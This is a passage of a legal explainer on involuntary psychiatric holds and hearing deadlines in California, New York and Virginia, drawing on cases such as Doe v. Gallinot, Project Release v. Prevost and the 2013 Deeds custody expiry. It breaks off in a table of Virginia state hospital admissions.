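On February 27, 1975, a Santa Monica police officer answered a call about a car parked in a driveway near a hospital and met a man whom the court records call John Doe. According to the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's decision in *Doe v. Gallinot* (1979), Doe owned and managed several apartment buildings and had gone to the hospital to look for his girlfriend. He ran from the officer, said he did not want to die and talked about mental telepathy. Officers handcuffed him, and a psychiatric nurse interviewed him in the police car and concluded that he was gravely disabled.

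Nobody checked whether Doe could provide for his own food, clothing or shelter, the only needs that counted at the time. He was carrying a driver's license and $20, and he had a furnished apartment with food in it.

An ambulance took him in restraints to Camarillo State Hospital, where a doctor placed him in seclusion and ordered injections of antipsychotic drugs. The hold lasted about 120 hours because the weekend did not count toward the 72-hour limit. On March 4, a physician and a psychiatric technician certified him for 14 more days.

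Doe asked for judicial review and appeared in court on March 7, but the judge postponed the hearing so that Doe could hire his own lawyer. His public defender asked that he not be so heavily sedated at the next hearing. Hospital staff still gave him Thorazine, an antipsychotic, at 8 pm the night before. On March 11 the judge ordered his release, and he left the next day.

Habeas corpus had worked for Doe, though slowly. He argued in a later lawsuit that the state could not rely on patients to start the review themselves. The district court agreed, finding that patients were often medicated when they had to decide whether to challenge their detention. Many depended on hospital staff to explain their rights. Camarillo's medical director estimated that about 25 percent of certified patients did not understand the explanation of habeas corpus. The local court also sat only on Tuesdays and Fridays.

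State officials appealed. The Ninth Circuit weighed the patient's interest in liberty, the risk of error and the burden of extra hearings on the state. The judges called habeas corpus "illusory" protection for people who could not realistically be expected to request it. They added that if habeas hearings were accurate, reserving them for patients able to ask made even less sense.

The officials said that testifying would take psychiatrists away from treating patients. The judges answered that this burden was largely hypothetical, because a neutral person other than a judge could conduct the hearing. The district court had wanted someone independent of the hospital, but the Ninth Circuit noted that a decision-maker inside the hospital would often be enough.

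Both courts relied on habeas petition figures as evidence of mistaken detentions. In Los Angeles County in 1975, patients filed about 1,750 petitions. Judges granted 30 percent, and hospitals discharged another 19 percent of the patients before their hearings. These figures probably overstate the error rate among all certified patients, because some discharged patients may have recovered and patients with strong cases may have been more likely to file.

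Camarillo's own figures are better evidence for an automatic hearing. Of its certified patients in 1975, 35 percent asked for review and 6 percent won release. In 1976, 80 percent asked and 12 percent won. About 17 percent of requests therefore succeeded in 1975 and 15 percent in 1976. If the patients who did not ask in 1975 had all had weak cases, the success rate should have fallen much further when so many more patients asked. Two years of figures from one hospital cannot settle the matter, but they suggest that some of the patients who did not ask would have won.

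In 1981, the Ninth Circuit upheld the requirement of a probable cause hearing by the seventh day of confinement. The ruling covered only people certified as gravely disabled, because the plaintiff, Doe, had not challenged detention for dangerousness. Before the ruling, the state had tried and failed to get a bill through the legislature. LegalFix's *CA Welf & Inst Code § 5276.2* (2019) cites a 1982 act as the source of one of the current hearing rules. The hearing now applies to all three grounds for certification.

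The current deadlines usually fit the seven-day limit, since 72 hours plus four days makes seven days, but they may not at a facility that excludes weekends from the 72 hours. If a hold there begins on a Friday afternoon and the facility certifies the person the following Wednesday, section 5256 alone would allow a hearing as late as Sunday, nine days after the detention began.

### Habeas corpus beside the hearing

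Patients can still ask a superior court judge to release them. Everyone detained under the Act's involuntary treatment provisions has this right (Public.Law, *Welfare and Institutions Code section 5275*). In 2007, it covered only people detained by certification (Justia, *2007 California Welfare and Institutions Code Article 5. Judicial Review*).

A patient, or someone acting for them, can request release by telling a member of the treatment staff. The staff member must promptly give the person making the request a form to sign or mark, and the facility must notify the court as soon as possible. Anyone who intentionally violates these rules commits a misdemeanor.

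Public.Law's *CA Welf & Inst Code Section 5276* requires the court to appoint a lawyer if the patient wants one, and to either release the patient or hold an evidentiary hearing within two judicial days after the petition is filed. The judge must release anyone who is neither dangerous nor gravely disabled. The judge must also release the patient if staff never advised them of voluntary treatment, if they had accepted it, or if the facility lacks the necessary staff, equipment or designation.

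The California Court of Appeal enforced the two-day limit strictly in *In re M.G.* (2022). M.G., a deaf woman certified in Santa Clara County, filed a petition on a Friday and was due in court the following Tuesday. She needed two sign language interpreters, but neither was available, so the judge postponed the hearing until Thursday. The appeal judges accepted that the delay had a legitimate reason but held that the statute allows no exceptions and that the court should have released her when the deadline passed. By the time they ruled, the facility had already released her.

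| | Certification review hearing | Habeas corpus |
|---|---|---|
| How it starts | Automatically | At the request of the patient or someone acting for them |
| Deadline | Four days after certification, or seven days after first detention for people not certified | Two judicial days after filing |
| Who decides | A commissioner, referee or hearing officer | A superior court judge |
| Help for the patient | An attorney or advocate | A private or court-appointed lawyer |
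| If the deadline passes | Section 5256 names no consequence | Release |

In M.G.'s case, the judges relied partly on the wording of section 5276, which gives the court only two options, a timely hearing or release. Section 5256, which covers the automatic certification hearing, has no such wording, so a patient whose hearing is late may need a habeas petition to get out.

A request for habeas corpus replaces the automatic certification review hearing. If the patient withdraws the request, that hearing must take place within four days of the withdrawal. Disability Rights California warns that choosing habeas corpus may cause delay and advises patients to speak to a lawyer or advocate first.

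If the court had received Marta's habeas petition on Thursday afternoon, it would have had until Monday, the day of her automatic hearing, to hear it, so habeas would not necessarily have been faster. The San Diego flow chart indicates that patients can seek habeas after a certification review hearing. She could therefore attend the automatic hearing first and petition a judge if she lost.

### How many holds reach a hearing

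The California Department of Health Care Services' *California Involuntary Detentions Data Report* counted 102,561 holds of up to 72 hours between July 2021 and June 2022, 82,903 of them for adults. Counties reported 30,018 certifications for 14-day treatment in the same period. That is 29 percent of the number of holds, but the ratio is unreliable because Los Angeles County reported 33,317 holds and no certification figure, while Sonoma County reported 7,364 certifications and 2,078 holds.

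Without those two counties, the ratio of certifications to holds is about 34 percent. It was 24 percent in San Bernardino County and 42 percent in Orange County, and the department did not mark either county's data as incomplete. The totals count events and do not follow individual patients, so this ratio is only a rough estimate of the share of holds that lead to certification. At Camarillo in 1975 and 1976, the equivalent figure was about 41 percent.

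There is no reliable statewide figure for how often certification hearings end in release. A 2022 law, SB 929, requires the courts to supply the number of hearings and their outcomes, but many counties hire hearing officers themselves, so their courts never collect the results. In the department's *2026 Lanterman-Petris-Short (LPS) Act Annual Report* (2026), which covers 2024, only 16 of the 58 superior courts could report how many certification hearings took place, and 15 could report whether the officer found probable cause. Forty-six could report the number of habeas petitions.

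The report gives these counts of courts but no statewide total for outcomes, and the department concludes that its data are not yet good enough to evaluate the system. Even a complete release rate would be hard to interpret. A low rate might mean that clinicians rarely certify people without good reason, or that hearing officers rarely disagree with the clinicians. Hospitals may also discharge patients before the hearing when the case for holding them is weak. That would lower the rate even if the hospitals released them because a hearing was coming.

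### Holds that end within 72 hours

If about a third of holds lead to certification, most people on holds never have a certification review hearing. At the hearing, the officer decides whether there is probable cause for further treatment, and may find it even if the original hold was a mistake. Both courts in *Doe v. Gallinot* accepted the first 72 hours as an emergency measure and required a hearing only for detention beyond that.

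People on a 72-hour hold can now request habeas corpus, but the hold may expire before a judge hears the case. If Marta had asked for release soon after her admission on Tuesday afternoon and her petition had reached the court on Wednesday, the court would have had until Friday to hold a hearing, a day after her hold ended. Someone detained on a Friday afternoon has even less chance of a timely hearing, because Saturday and Sunday are not judicial days.

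## New York: up to fifteen days on physicians' findings

Under section 9.39 of New York's Mental Hygiene Law, which covers emergency admissions, a hospital can keep a person for up to fifteen days on the findings of two physicians. A judge hears the case only if somebody asks, whereas California gives every certified patient a hearing about a week into the detention.

### Two physicians and fifteen days

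Section 9.39, in FindLaw's text as of January 2026, applies to people who appear to have a mental illness that calls for immediate hospital care and is likely to result in serious harm to themselves or others. A physician on the hospital's staff must examine the person and find that they meet these criteria. Within 48 hours, a second physician, from the psychiatric staff, must examine them and reach the same conclusion, or the hospital must release them. If the second physician confirms the finding, the detention can last up to fifteen days.

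A court becomes involved only if someone requests a hearing in writing. The request can come from the patient, a relative, a friend or the Mental Hygiene Legal Service, a state agency that represents psychiatric patients. At each emergency admission, the hospital must notify the Service and up to three people the patient names in writing. The hearing must take place within five days after the hospital receives the request, unless the patient asks for more time.

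A county court or the state supreme court, which in New York is a trial court, hears the case. The judge decides whether there is "reasonable cause to believe" that the patient needs immediate inpatient care and that serious harm is likely without it. If the hospital wins, it may keep the patient only until the fifteenth day after admission, so losing the hearing does not lengthen the emergency detention. The order is not a ruling that the patient is mentally ill.

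After fifteen days, the hospital must discharge the patient unless the patient agrees to stay or staff use the state's ordinary procedure for involuntary admission, which requires an application and medical certificates. That procedure allows 60 days before the hospital must apply for a court order, according to the federal appeals decision *Project Release v. James Prevost* (2d Cir. 1983). The 60 days run from the date the hospital first received the patient, so if nobody requests a hearing, a patient could spend about two months there before the hospital's director has to go to a judge.

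Suppose officers had found Marta, the invented patient in California, on a New York highway ramp, and a staff physician had admitted her at 8 pm on Monday. A psychiatrist would have to confirm the finding by 8 pm on Wednesday. In California, she automatically had a hearing the following Monday. To be sure of one by that day in New York, she or someone else would have to request it by Wednesday. If her brother learned only on the tenth day that she had a right to a hearing, it might not take place until the fifteenth, when the emergency detention ends anyway.

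Some patients first go to a comprehensive psychiatric emergency program, which has its own rules in section 9.40. According to FindLaw's *Emergency observation, care and treatment in comprehensive psychiatric emergency program*, the time limits in that section start when emergency room staff first register the person. Time spent waiting to see a psychiatrist therefore counts toward those limits.

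### Why one survey lists New York at 48 hours

The North Dakota Legislature's 2016 table of holding periods cites section 9.39 and lists New York at "up to 48 hours." That is the deadline for the second physician's examination, after which detention can continue for almost two weeks. With the fifteen-day limit, New York would have had the longest hold in the table, ahead of Alabama's seven days. The survey by Hedman and colleagues probably left out the fifteen-day limit too, since the longest hold it reported was ten days.

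Neither the 48 hours nor the fifteen days is the wait for a judge, which depends on when someone makes a request.

Hedman and colleagues also included New York among the nine states where a judge had to approve a hold before admission. Section 9.39 does not require this approval. They may have counted a separate provision that lets a court, acting on a sworn statement, order officers to bring in a person who appears dangerous.

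### When the state may detain first and hear later

The Fourteenth Amendment bars states from taking liberty or property without due process of law, which usually means notice and a hearing beforehand. Courts have long made an exception for emergencies. A standard authority for this exception is the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *North American Cold Storage Company v. City of Chicago* (1908), which concerned 47 barrels of poultry.

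A Chicago ordinance allowed health inspectors to seize and destroy food unfit for people to eat. Inspectors decided that the poultry in a company's warehouse was putrid and demanded that the company hand it over. The company refused, and the city stopped it from doing business. The company argued that it should have had a hearing before the city could condemn the food.

The Court disagreed, because rotten food could make people ill while the parties waited for a hearing. LSU's *The Classic Case of Destruction of Bad Food without a Hearing*, a public health law resource, notes that the owner could still sue afterwards, despite the inspectors' one-sided decision. The officials could then defend themselves only by proving that the food was unfit.

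The ruling went further than a strict emergency would require. The company ran a cold store and could have kept the poultry frozen until a hearing, but the U.S. Supreme Court held that this did not entitle the owner to one and that the legislature had wide discretion over whether to provide it.

A psychiatric patient has a better claim to an early hearing than the owner of the poultry. The city can pay for food it should not have destroyed, but a hospital cannot give back two weeks of someone's life. A hearing during the hold is also useful because the judge can end the hold. Once the patient is in a locked ward, the danger that justified acting before a hearing has receded, and the remaining reasons for delay are the time needed to observe the patient and prepare the case.

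In *Doe v. Gallinot*, the Ninth Circuit used the balancing test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), which does not specify a number of days. The Second Circuit, which covers New York, later disagreed with the Ninth on whether a psychiatric hearing must be automatic.

### Project Release v. Prevost

Project Release was a nonprofit corporation of current and former psychiatric patients. In July 1978, it and Carrie Greene, a patient at Creedmoor Psychiatric Center in Queens, sued New York officials. The plaintiffs wanted a preliminary hearing for every involuntary patient within 48 hours and a full hearing within five days.

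Greene had entered Creedmoor as an emergency patient on April 22. Six days later the hospital changed her status to voluntary. She then gave notice that she wanted to leave, but staff did not let her, and on May 4 they made her an involuntary patient on two physicians' signatures. She asked for release on May 11, and a judge refused after a hearing on May 23. A jury also decided in July that she should stay. Creedmoor discharged her at the end of December.

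The Second Circuit, which covers New York, Connecticut and Vermont, upheld the law in 1983. Its judges acknowledged that they would have been inclined to doubt a system that offered nothing except fifteen or sixty days without a hearing. They concluded that New York's other safeguards made up for the delay:

- Several physicians examined the patient, and the legal service received notice of the admission.
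- The patient, a relative, a friend or the legal service could demand a hearing within five days.
- Patients who could not afford a lawyer got one at public expense for any court hearing.
- Habeas corpus remained available.

The plaintiffs cited courts that had required earlier hearings. The judges replied that some of those cases involved harsher laws, such as a Wisconsin statute that allowed 145 days without a hearing and gave no right to a lawyer. They gave more weight to their objection that those courts had treated commitment as equivalent to imprisonment for a crime.

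They relied on *Addington v. Texas* (1979) for the difference between the two. The Supreme Court refused to require proof beyond reasonable doubt for civil commitment, partly because professional review and the concern of family and friends give continuous opportunities to correct a mistake. The Court also allowed states' procedures to vary above a constitutional minimum. The Second Circuit agreed with the trial judge that a procedure's fairness should not depend on a fixed number of days or hours.

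An emergency patient has had no hearing, so their position is more like that of someone police have just arrested than that of a convicted prisoner, who has already had a trial. *Addington* dealt with the standard of proof at a commitment hearing, not with how long a state may wait before holding one.

### Relying on patients to ask

Two years earlier, the Ninth Circuit had refused to rely on patients to request review. The Second Circuit found that decision unpersuasive but did not discuss how medication or illness might keep a patient from requesting review.

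New York addresses this problem better than California did. Its legal service learns of every admission and can request a hearing itself. A patient too sedated or confused to write a letter asking for a hearing may still get one if a lawyer from the service visits early and acts. This protection is much weaker if the lawyer visits late or waits for instructions that the patient cannot give.

Relatives and friends are less dependable. The hospital has to notify them only if the patient names them in writing, and a patient too ill to ask for a hearing may also be too ill to name anyone. Some patients have no one to name, or were brought in at the urging of the relatives who would receive the notice.

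The court had little evidence of how these procedures worked in practice. The plaintiffs had not submitted affidavits or other proof, and the opinion does not report how many patients asked for hearings or won them. Greene's hearing took place on May 23, twelve days after she asked to be released, although the statute required a hearing within five days of a patient's request for one. Her request for release may not have been a formal demand for a hearing, and she did not allege that the hospital had broken the statute.

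The judges therefore ruled only on the law as written. They called it "an open question" whether New York applied the law constitutionally, and a patient with evidence of late visits or missed deadlines could still bring a challenge.

### From 48 hours to 45 days

The Second Circuit's list of earlier decisions covers much of the range. Most of these courts struck down a state's procedures and set a deadline, but the last two in the table upheld the existing law.

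| Decision | When the first hearing had to take place | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| *Wessel v. Pryor* (Arkansas, 1978) | Appearance before a judge within 24 hours, then a probable cause hearing within 72 hours | Required |
| *Lessard v. Schmidt* (Wisconsin, 1972) | 48 hours | Required |
| *State ex rel. Doe v. Madonna* (Minnesota, 1980) | 72 hours | Required |
| *Doremus v. Farrell* (Nebraska, 1975) | Five days | Required |
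| *Lynch v. Baxley* (Alabama, 1974) | Seven days | Required |
| *Project Release v. Prevost* (New York, 1983) | Five days after a request, with up to fifteen days' emergency detention if nobody asks | Upheld |
| *Logan v. Arafeh* (Connecticut, 1972) | 45 days | Upheld |

The longest period comes from *Logan v. Arafeh* (1972), a case that patients at Connecticut Valley Hospital brought in the U.S. District Court for Connecticut. A hospital could confine someone for up to 45 days before a court ruled on the detention if a physician certified that the person was dangerous. Three judges accepted this because the patient would get notice and judicial review before any commitment became final.

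The Supreme Court affirmed *Logan* in 1973 without a written opinion. Such an affirmance binds lower courts on the precise issue decided but does not endorse the reasoning, and several courts later required much earlier hearings under other states' laws. Connecticut has since shortened the period. The state's *Commitment Under Physician's Emergency Certificate* gives a limit of 15 days, plus up to 15 more if someone has applied to the probate court for commitment. A psychiatrist must examine the patient within 24 hours of admission.

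The rule for criminal suspects is stricter. In *County of Riverside v. McLaughlin* (1991), the Supreme Court held that after an arrest without a warrant, a judge should normally decide within 48 hours, including weekends, whether there was probable cause. If the decision comes later, the government must show an emergency or other extraordinary circumstance. A shorter delay can also be unlawful if, for instance, officers used it to look for evidence to justify the arrest.

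New York also sets a 48-hour deadline for psychiatric patients, but gives the decision to a second physician. That physician can examine the patient and may notice an error that a judge reading a file would miss. But the physician works for the hospital holding the patient and does not rule on whether the detention is lawful.

A judge's review after an arrest can be a quick reading of a sworn statement, with neither the suspect nor a lawyer present. New York could add the same kind of review to emergency admissions without taking psychiatrists away from their wards for long. It would protect patients less than a full hearing, because they could not respond to the hospital's account.

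### What the courts have not settled

The Supreme Court has never set a deadline for a hearing after an emergency psychiatric admission. *McLaughlin* applied the Fourth Amendment to arrests, while *Project Release* applied the due process clause to hospital detention. The Fourth Amendment also covers an officer's decision to take someone to a hospital, so a patient could argue that *McLaughlin*'s 48-hour rule should apply from that point. The best reply is that a medical examination replaces the officer's judgment within 48 hours.

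The law has also changed since 1983. Both original grounds for emergency admission required danger shown by threats, violence or other dangerous conduct. The trial judge in *Project Release* read this as requiring some overt act, and the plaintiffs conceded on appeal that section 9.39 met the constitutional standard on that reading. The third ground, which the legislature added in 2025, does not mention conduct, so the concession does not cover it. The state can still argue that the appeals court did not consider an overt act constitutionally necessary as long as the hospital had to show that the patient was dangerous.

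### Damages for a wrongful hold

A patient released before a judge hears the case may still sue. The Second Circuit's *Rodriguez v. City of New York* (1995) sets out what the patient must prove.

On May 25, 1991, Florangel Rodriguez went to Bellevue, a city hospital, because her roommate had told her she could get free sleeping pills there. Eileen Sweeney, a second-year resident, interviewed her and decided she was a danger to herself. Douglas Lee, a psychiatrist, read Sweeney's notes, examined Rodriguez the next day and agreed. Another doctor released her on May 28, and the city's hospital corporation then sent her a bill.

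According to Sweeney's notes, Rodriguez said that she wished she would die and that she would not care if a car hit her. Rodriguez denied making either statement. Sweeney also recorded "no clear suicidal plan at present." Rodriguez said that she had cried because of painful questions about her annulled marriage and because she realized that the doctor meant to keep her. She said that the first interview lasted 20 minutes and the second ten, while Sweeney said that the first lasted an hour and 20 minutes.

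The trial judge dismissed the claims, reasoning that Rodriguez's crying, sleeplessness and other symptoms counted as conduct showing danger. The Second Circuit sent the case back for trial. It held that due process requires doctors to use a method with "some reasonable degree of accuracy," though they do not have to be right. Their decision must not fall substantially below the medical profession's generally accepted standards.

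The experts disagreed about what those standards were, so that was a question for a jury. Peter Stastny, the psychiatrist who testified for Rodriguez, thought a short interview without checking the disputed statements was far from adequate. Michael Allen, who ran Bellevue's psychiatric emergency program, thought many psychiatrists would have held her on the undisputed facts alone. The judges noted that a jury might discount Allen's defense of his own colleagues. It might also consider that Sweeney answered "I am not sure" when a lawyer asked whether section 9.39 required a mental illness.

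To win damages, a patient in Rodriguez's position therefore has to show that:

1. The doctors' decision fell substantially below accepted professional standards. Proof that the patient was not in fact dangerous is not enough.
2. Immunity does not protect them. Individual officials are immune from damages for reasonable mistakes, but not if they were plainly incompetent or knowingly broke the law.

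This immunity does not protect the city or its hospital corporation, but a patient suing them under federal civil rights law generally has to show that an official policy or custom caused the harm. The immunity also does not block a request to expunge the hospital record, so Rodriguez could seek that remedy even if the doctors did not have to pay damages.

More than four years after the hold, she was still waiting for a trial. Patients in private hospitals face a further obstacle because the Second Circuit held in 2014 that a private hospital and its doctors were not acting for the state when they committed a patient, which leaves them largely dependent on state law.

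The owner of the condemned poultry had a better remedy than Rodriguez in one respect. Under the 1908 decision, officials who destroyed food had to prove afterwards that they had been right about it. Rodriguez had to prove that her doctors had performed badly, which is much harder than proving that they were wrong. Modern immunity rules might protect food inspectors too, but courts cannot assume that a lawsuit will compensate everyone a hospital holds by mistake.

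*Rodriguez* also gives reason for caution about the second physician's examination. Lee examined Rodriguez within the 48-hour deadline, but he had already read his colleague's notes and relied on statements that Rodriguez said she never made. A second doctor who starts from an inaccurate record may repeat its errors.

### New York City's removals

The dispute over who counts as a danger to themselves is most visible in cases involving homeless people. In October 1987, a psychiatrist with Project HELP, a team that looked for severely ill people on the streets, decided that a woman living on a Manhattan pavement needed immediate hospitalization. She is identified in court papers as Billie Boggs. A trial judge ordered her release, but a state appeals court reversed the order, accepting that serious self-neglect could make a person dangerous to herself.

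In November 2022, Mayor Eric Adams directed police officers and outreach workers to apply this broader view by involuntarily taking people to hospitals if they seemed mentally ill and unable to meet their basic needs, even without a recent violent or suicidal act. Officers and outreach clinicians have their own legal powers to transport people, but admission under section 9.39 still requires a hospital physician's finding.

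New York City reported more than 7,000 involuntary transports in 2024, most of them started by police. Many took place in homes rather than on the streets or subway, so the total doesn't measure how many homeless people were transported. It doesn't measure admissions either, because an emergency physician can send the person home the same day. To judge whether officers are choosing the right people, the city would need to record whether each person was admitted or discharged and what happened to them afterwards.

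New York amended section 9.39 in 2025. The New York State Senate's *Emergency admissions for immediate observation, care, and treatment*, an older text of the section, lists only danger to self and danger to others as grounds for admission. The current text adds a substantial risk of physical harm that arises because mental illness leaves the person unable or unwilling to provide for "essential needs such as food, clothing, necessary medical care, personal safety, or shelter."

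These are the same five needs that California's law has listed since SB 43, but New York did not make addiction alone a ground for admission. A New York patient must also face a substantial risk of physical harm, so sleeping outdoors alone would not be enough. Cases in which someone refuses help are harder to judge. A man with schizophrenia may meet the new ground if he turns down a shelter because he thinks the staff are poisoning him, but he should not if he turns it down because someone robbed him there last month. An officer who meets him for five minutes may not be able to tell which reason is real.

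Supporters argue that under the old wording, clinicians had to wait for a threat or a suicide attempt while someone developed frostbite or an infection went untreated. The courts had already accepted self-neglect as a danger in some cases, but many doctors and officers do not read case law, and stating the ground explicitly makes clear what they may do. An explicit ground also gives a patient's lawyer specific elements to contest at a hearing.

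Opponents want narrower grounds for involuntary hospitalization. In its *Legislative Memo* on an earlier commitment bill, the New York Civil Liberties Union argued that the state should hospitalize people involuntarily only when their observed behavior shows an imminent physical danger. The union's lawyers had also represented the plaintiffs in *Project Release*. Hospitalization may also cause harm. In Pennsylvania cases where physicians would disagree about whether to hospitalize, Emanuel and colleagues found that hospitalization nearly doubled deaths by suicide or overdose within three months. A broader standard is likely to bring in some cases of this kind, though New York's patients and hospitals may differ from Pennsylvania's.

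City programs can also influence decisions that the law gives to doctors. *Matter of MP v Ramesar* (2016), a New York case, concerned a man at Bellevue with antisocial personality disorder, for which hospital treatment is rarely appropriate. His treating psychiatrists found no underlying mental illness that a hospital stay would help. Staff still kept him in the emergency program for four more days and then moved him to an inpatient unit under section 9.39, in connection with Mayor Bill de Blasio's NYC Safe program.

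Zohran Mamdani, who became mayor in January 2026, campaigned on sending civilian teams instead of police to many mental health calls. A mayor can change who responds to those calls and how often responders take people to hospitals. But the essential-needs ground is now in state law, so hospital physicians can use it under any mayor.

The 2025 changes also require staff to make reasonable efforts to tell a patient's existing community mental health provider about the admission. If the patient leaves before reaching an inpatient psychiatric unit, the hospital must advise them about follow-up services and, if they have complex needs, coordinate with any care management program they already have. It must also refer them to other services, including housing programs, when these are clinically appropriate and available.

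## Virginia: a magistrate's order and the search for a bed

New York lets two physicians detain a person for up to fifteen days unless somebody asks for a hearing. In Virginia, a magistrate has to approve a psychiatric detention within hours, and Hedman and colleagues counted the state among 22 that require judicial approval. Virginia also had an unusually short limit on emergency custody until 2014, when the legislature extended it after a man was released because nobody had found him a psychiatric bed.

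### Two orders

An emergency custody order allows officers to take a person for an evaluation and keep them for up to eight hours. A temporary detention order then allows a psychiatric facility to keep them for up to 72 hours before a commitment hearing.

The Code of Virginia's *§ 37.2-808. Emergency custody; issuance and execution of order* governs emergency custody orders. Any responsible person can petition a magistrate under oath. The magistrate must issue the order on finding probable cause that someone has a mental illness, needs hospitalization or treatment, and is unwilling or unable to volunteer for it. There must also be a substantial likelihood that in the near future the person will seriously harm themselves or someone else, or will come to serious harm because they cannot protect themselves or meet their basic needs.

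Besides the petition, the magistrate may consider a doctor's recommendation, medical records, the person's past actions and treatment, and hearsay. The section does not require the magistrate to see the person or hear from a lawyer on their behalf, so the decision is normally ex parte.

A clinician from the community services board, the local public mental health agency, then evaluates the person. The Code of Virginia's *§ 37.2-809. Involuntary temporary detention; issuance and execution of order* requires this evaluation before the second order, unless a board clinician has examined the person in the past 72 hours or the evaluation would be seriously risky. The legal criteria are the same as for the first order. The magistrate has better evidence this time because a trained evaluator has met the person, but still hears the person's side only if the evaluator passes it on.

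Suppose an officer had taken Marta, the invented patient in the earlier sections, into custody in Virginia at 4:40 pm on Monday. The eight-hour limit would expire at 12:40 am on Tuesday. If officers served a temporary detention order at 11 pm on Monday, her hearing would have to take place by 11 pm on Thursday. In the California example, she waited until the following Monday.

Under the version of section 37.2-809 that takes effect in July 2027, a 72-hour period that ends on a Saturday, Sunday or holiday continues until the close of the next business day.

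### Custody without an order

An officer can take a person into custody without a magistrate's order if the officer's own observations or reliable reports from others establish probable cause. The eight-hour limit still applies. According to the disAbility Law Center of Virginia's report *Paperless ECOs Unseen and Untracked* (2025), the legislature added this power in 1995 to speed up the response to people who pose a risk and will not or cannot consent to treatment.

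Custody without a magistrate's order has since become the usual route. dLCV's *Between Custody and Care* (2026) describes officers starting custody this way "most of the time" and having a magistrate sign off later. The code section that gives officers this power does not mention a later sign-off, so for many people the first judicial decision the law requires is the one on temporary detention, after they have spent hours in custody.

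### The Deeds case

In 2013, an emergency custody order lasted four hours, and a magistrate could extend it once, by two hours. The Office of the State Inspector General's *Critical Incident Investigation* (2014) describes in detail a case in which an order expired after the full six hours. WTOP's *Va. report* (2014) identifies the man in custody as Gus Deeds, the 24-year-old son of State Senator Creigh Deeds.

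On the morning of November 18, 2013, a relative who was worried about Deeds's behavior called the Rockbridge area's community services board. Deeds would not go for help voluntarily, so at about 10:20 am the relative went to the Bath County Sheriff's Office to petition for a custody order. The local magistrate was unavailable, so one in a neighboring county heard the petition remotely. The magistrate received the paperwork at 11:03 and issued the order at 11:23. The order's time limit began when a deputy took Deeds into custody at 12:26 pm.

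| Time | Minutes | How the six hours went |
|---|---|---|
| 12:26 to 1:40 pm | 74 | The deputy drives Deeds to Bath Community Hospital, where a nurse begins the medical checks. Nobody tells the community services board. |
| 1:40 to 3:10 pm | 90 | A relative calls the board to ask where the evaluator is. He hands over another case and drives about 70 minutes from Lexington. |
| 3:10 to 3:45 pm | 35 | The evaluator talks to hospital staff and the relative. |
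| 3:45 to 4:45 pm | 60 | He evaluates Deeds, calls two hospitals about beds and gets the two-hour extension. He concludes that Deeds meets the criteria for temporary detention, and Deeds refuses voluntary treatment. |
| 4:45 to 6:26 pm | 101 | He looks for a bed. |

More than half of the time had passed before the evaluation started. Within five minutes of meeting Deeds, the evaluator was on the phone about beds, and investigators judged that he had too little uninterrupted time with Deeds for a thorough assessment. Another relative spoke to the evaluator by phone at 5:19 pm and later reported that they had discussed the risks of not hospitalizing Deeds. The evaluator left this call out of his screening report.

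He needed a bed because a temporary detention order had to name the facility that would take the person. His contact list had 26 private hospitals, five crisis units and three state hospitals, and each request could take an hour or more. Hospital staff would first want the medical results and the screening report, and then a doctor there would decide whether to admit the person.

The evaluator told investigators that he had contacted ten facilities. Phone records confirmed seven, in 20 calls totaling 59 minutes. Two of the other three told investigators that they had beds that day. Rockingham Memorial Hospital, which he did call, also told investigators that it had beds. He had hung up after two minutes on hold there and faxed the paperwork to a wrong number printed on his contact list.

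He did not call Western State Hospital, the state hospital for the region. Board staff said the hospital would not consider a patient until at least ten private facilities had refused. Western State was also moving to a new building that week and had asked the board to send patients elsewhere except in "true emergencies." Staff doubted that a patient who denied suicidal thoughts and had a follow-up appointment would qualify.

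At 6:26 pm the deputy told Deeds that the order had expired. The evaluator asked Deeds to stay while the search continued, but he refused. They agreed on a verbal safety plan with his relative and an appointment for the next morning, and he left the hospital at about 6:35.

The next day, Deeds stabbed his father several times and then died of a self-inflicted gunshot wound. Senator Deeds survived.

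### What the time limit did

A time limit on custody keeps people from being held indefinitely because officials are slow or disorganized. Officials were slow and disorganized in this case, and the limit ended Deeds's custody as the law required. But nobody had decided that it was safe to release him. The only clinician to assess his need for detention had concluded that he should be in a hospital, and he went home because a separate administrative task was unfinished.

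When a limit expires before the next step is ready, a legal system has three options. It can release the person, which puts them and those around them at risk. It can extend the detention, which removes the pressure to finish on time; some states have in practice let people wait in emergency departments well past the limit. Or it can require some institution to be ready in time. Virginia had chosen release, and the inspector general recommended separating the bed search from the detention order, so that a clinical finding would not be overridden for lack of a bed.

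With two more hours, the evaluator might have reached one of the hospitals with a bed, or he might have kept working from a list with a wrong number. No one can know whether a few days in a hospital would have prevented what happened.

The state already knew about such releases, which officials called "streeting." The Washington Times (2012) reported that facilities had turned down 200 people who needed detention in the year to March 2011, and that 72 orders were not carried out in three months later that year. Some people stayed in custody beyond six hours while staff kept looking for a bed.

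In 2012, an earlier inspector general recommended that each region have a senior official with the power to find a bed, and that staff contact a state hospital before releasing anyone. According to the Office of the State Inspector General, neither step needed funding. In December 2013, only four of 39 community services boards had a protocol based on the state's guidance for such cases. On November 20, two days after Deeds left the hospital, Rockbridge staff received the mobile numbers of three state officials to call before releasing someone.

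### The 2014 law

The legislature responded quickly, with Senator Deeds among those pressing for the changes. Virginia General Assembly's *VA SB260* (2014), approved that April, made four main changes:

- Emergency custody can last eight hours, without an extension.
- A state hospital must admit a person who meets the criteria for temporary detention if no other facility has agreed to by the time custody ends. Officials call this the "bed of last resort" rule.
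- Staff can keep looking for another facility for four hours after the state hospital takes the person.
- Temporary detention can last 72 hours before a hearing, up from 48.

The Washington Examiner's *Va. inspector general report issued in Deeds case* describes the new law as allowing 12 hours to find a bed. The 12 hours are the eight hours of custody plus four more hours of searching. The person should be in a state hospital by the time those last four hours begin.

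The current code keeps the eight-hour limit and the extra four hours. Arlington County's guide for residents, *Emergency Custody, Temporary Detention, and Involuntary Commitment*, says the law limits temporary detention to 72 hours, with some exceptions. State hospitals still have a duty to admit. Under the Code of Virginia's *§ 37.2-809.1. Facility of temporary detention*, "under no circumstances" may a state hospital refuse someone who meets the criteria unless another suitable facility agrees to take them. The board must now alert the state hospital as soon as it learns that someone needs an evaluation.

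The law also created an online registry of available beds and required officers to notify the board as soon as practicable after taking someone into custody. In the Deeds case, prompt notice might have saved up to 74 minutes.

### Full hospitals

In the law's first years, the state reported that no one who needed a bed had gone without one. State hospitals then filled up. The figures below are for fiscal years ending on June 30 and come from the *Annual Report on the Implementation of 2014 ECO and TDO Law Changes* (2026) by the state's Department of Behavioral Health and Developmental Services (DBHDS).

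| Fiscal year | Last-resort admissions | All state hospital admissions | People waiting, on average |
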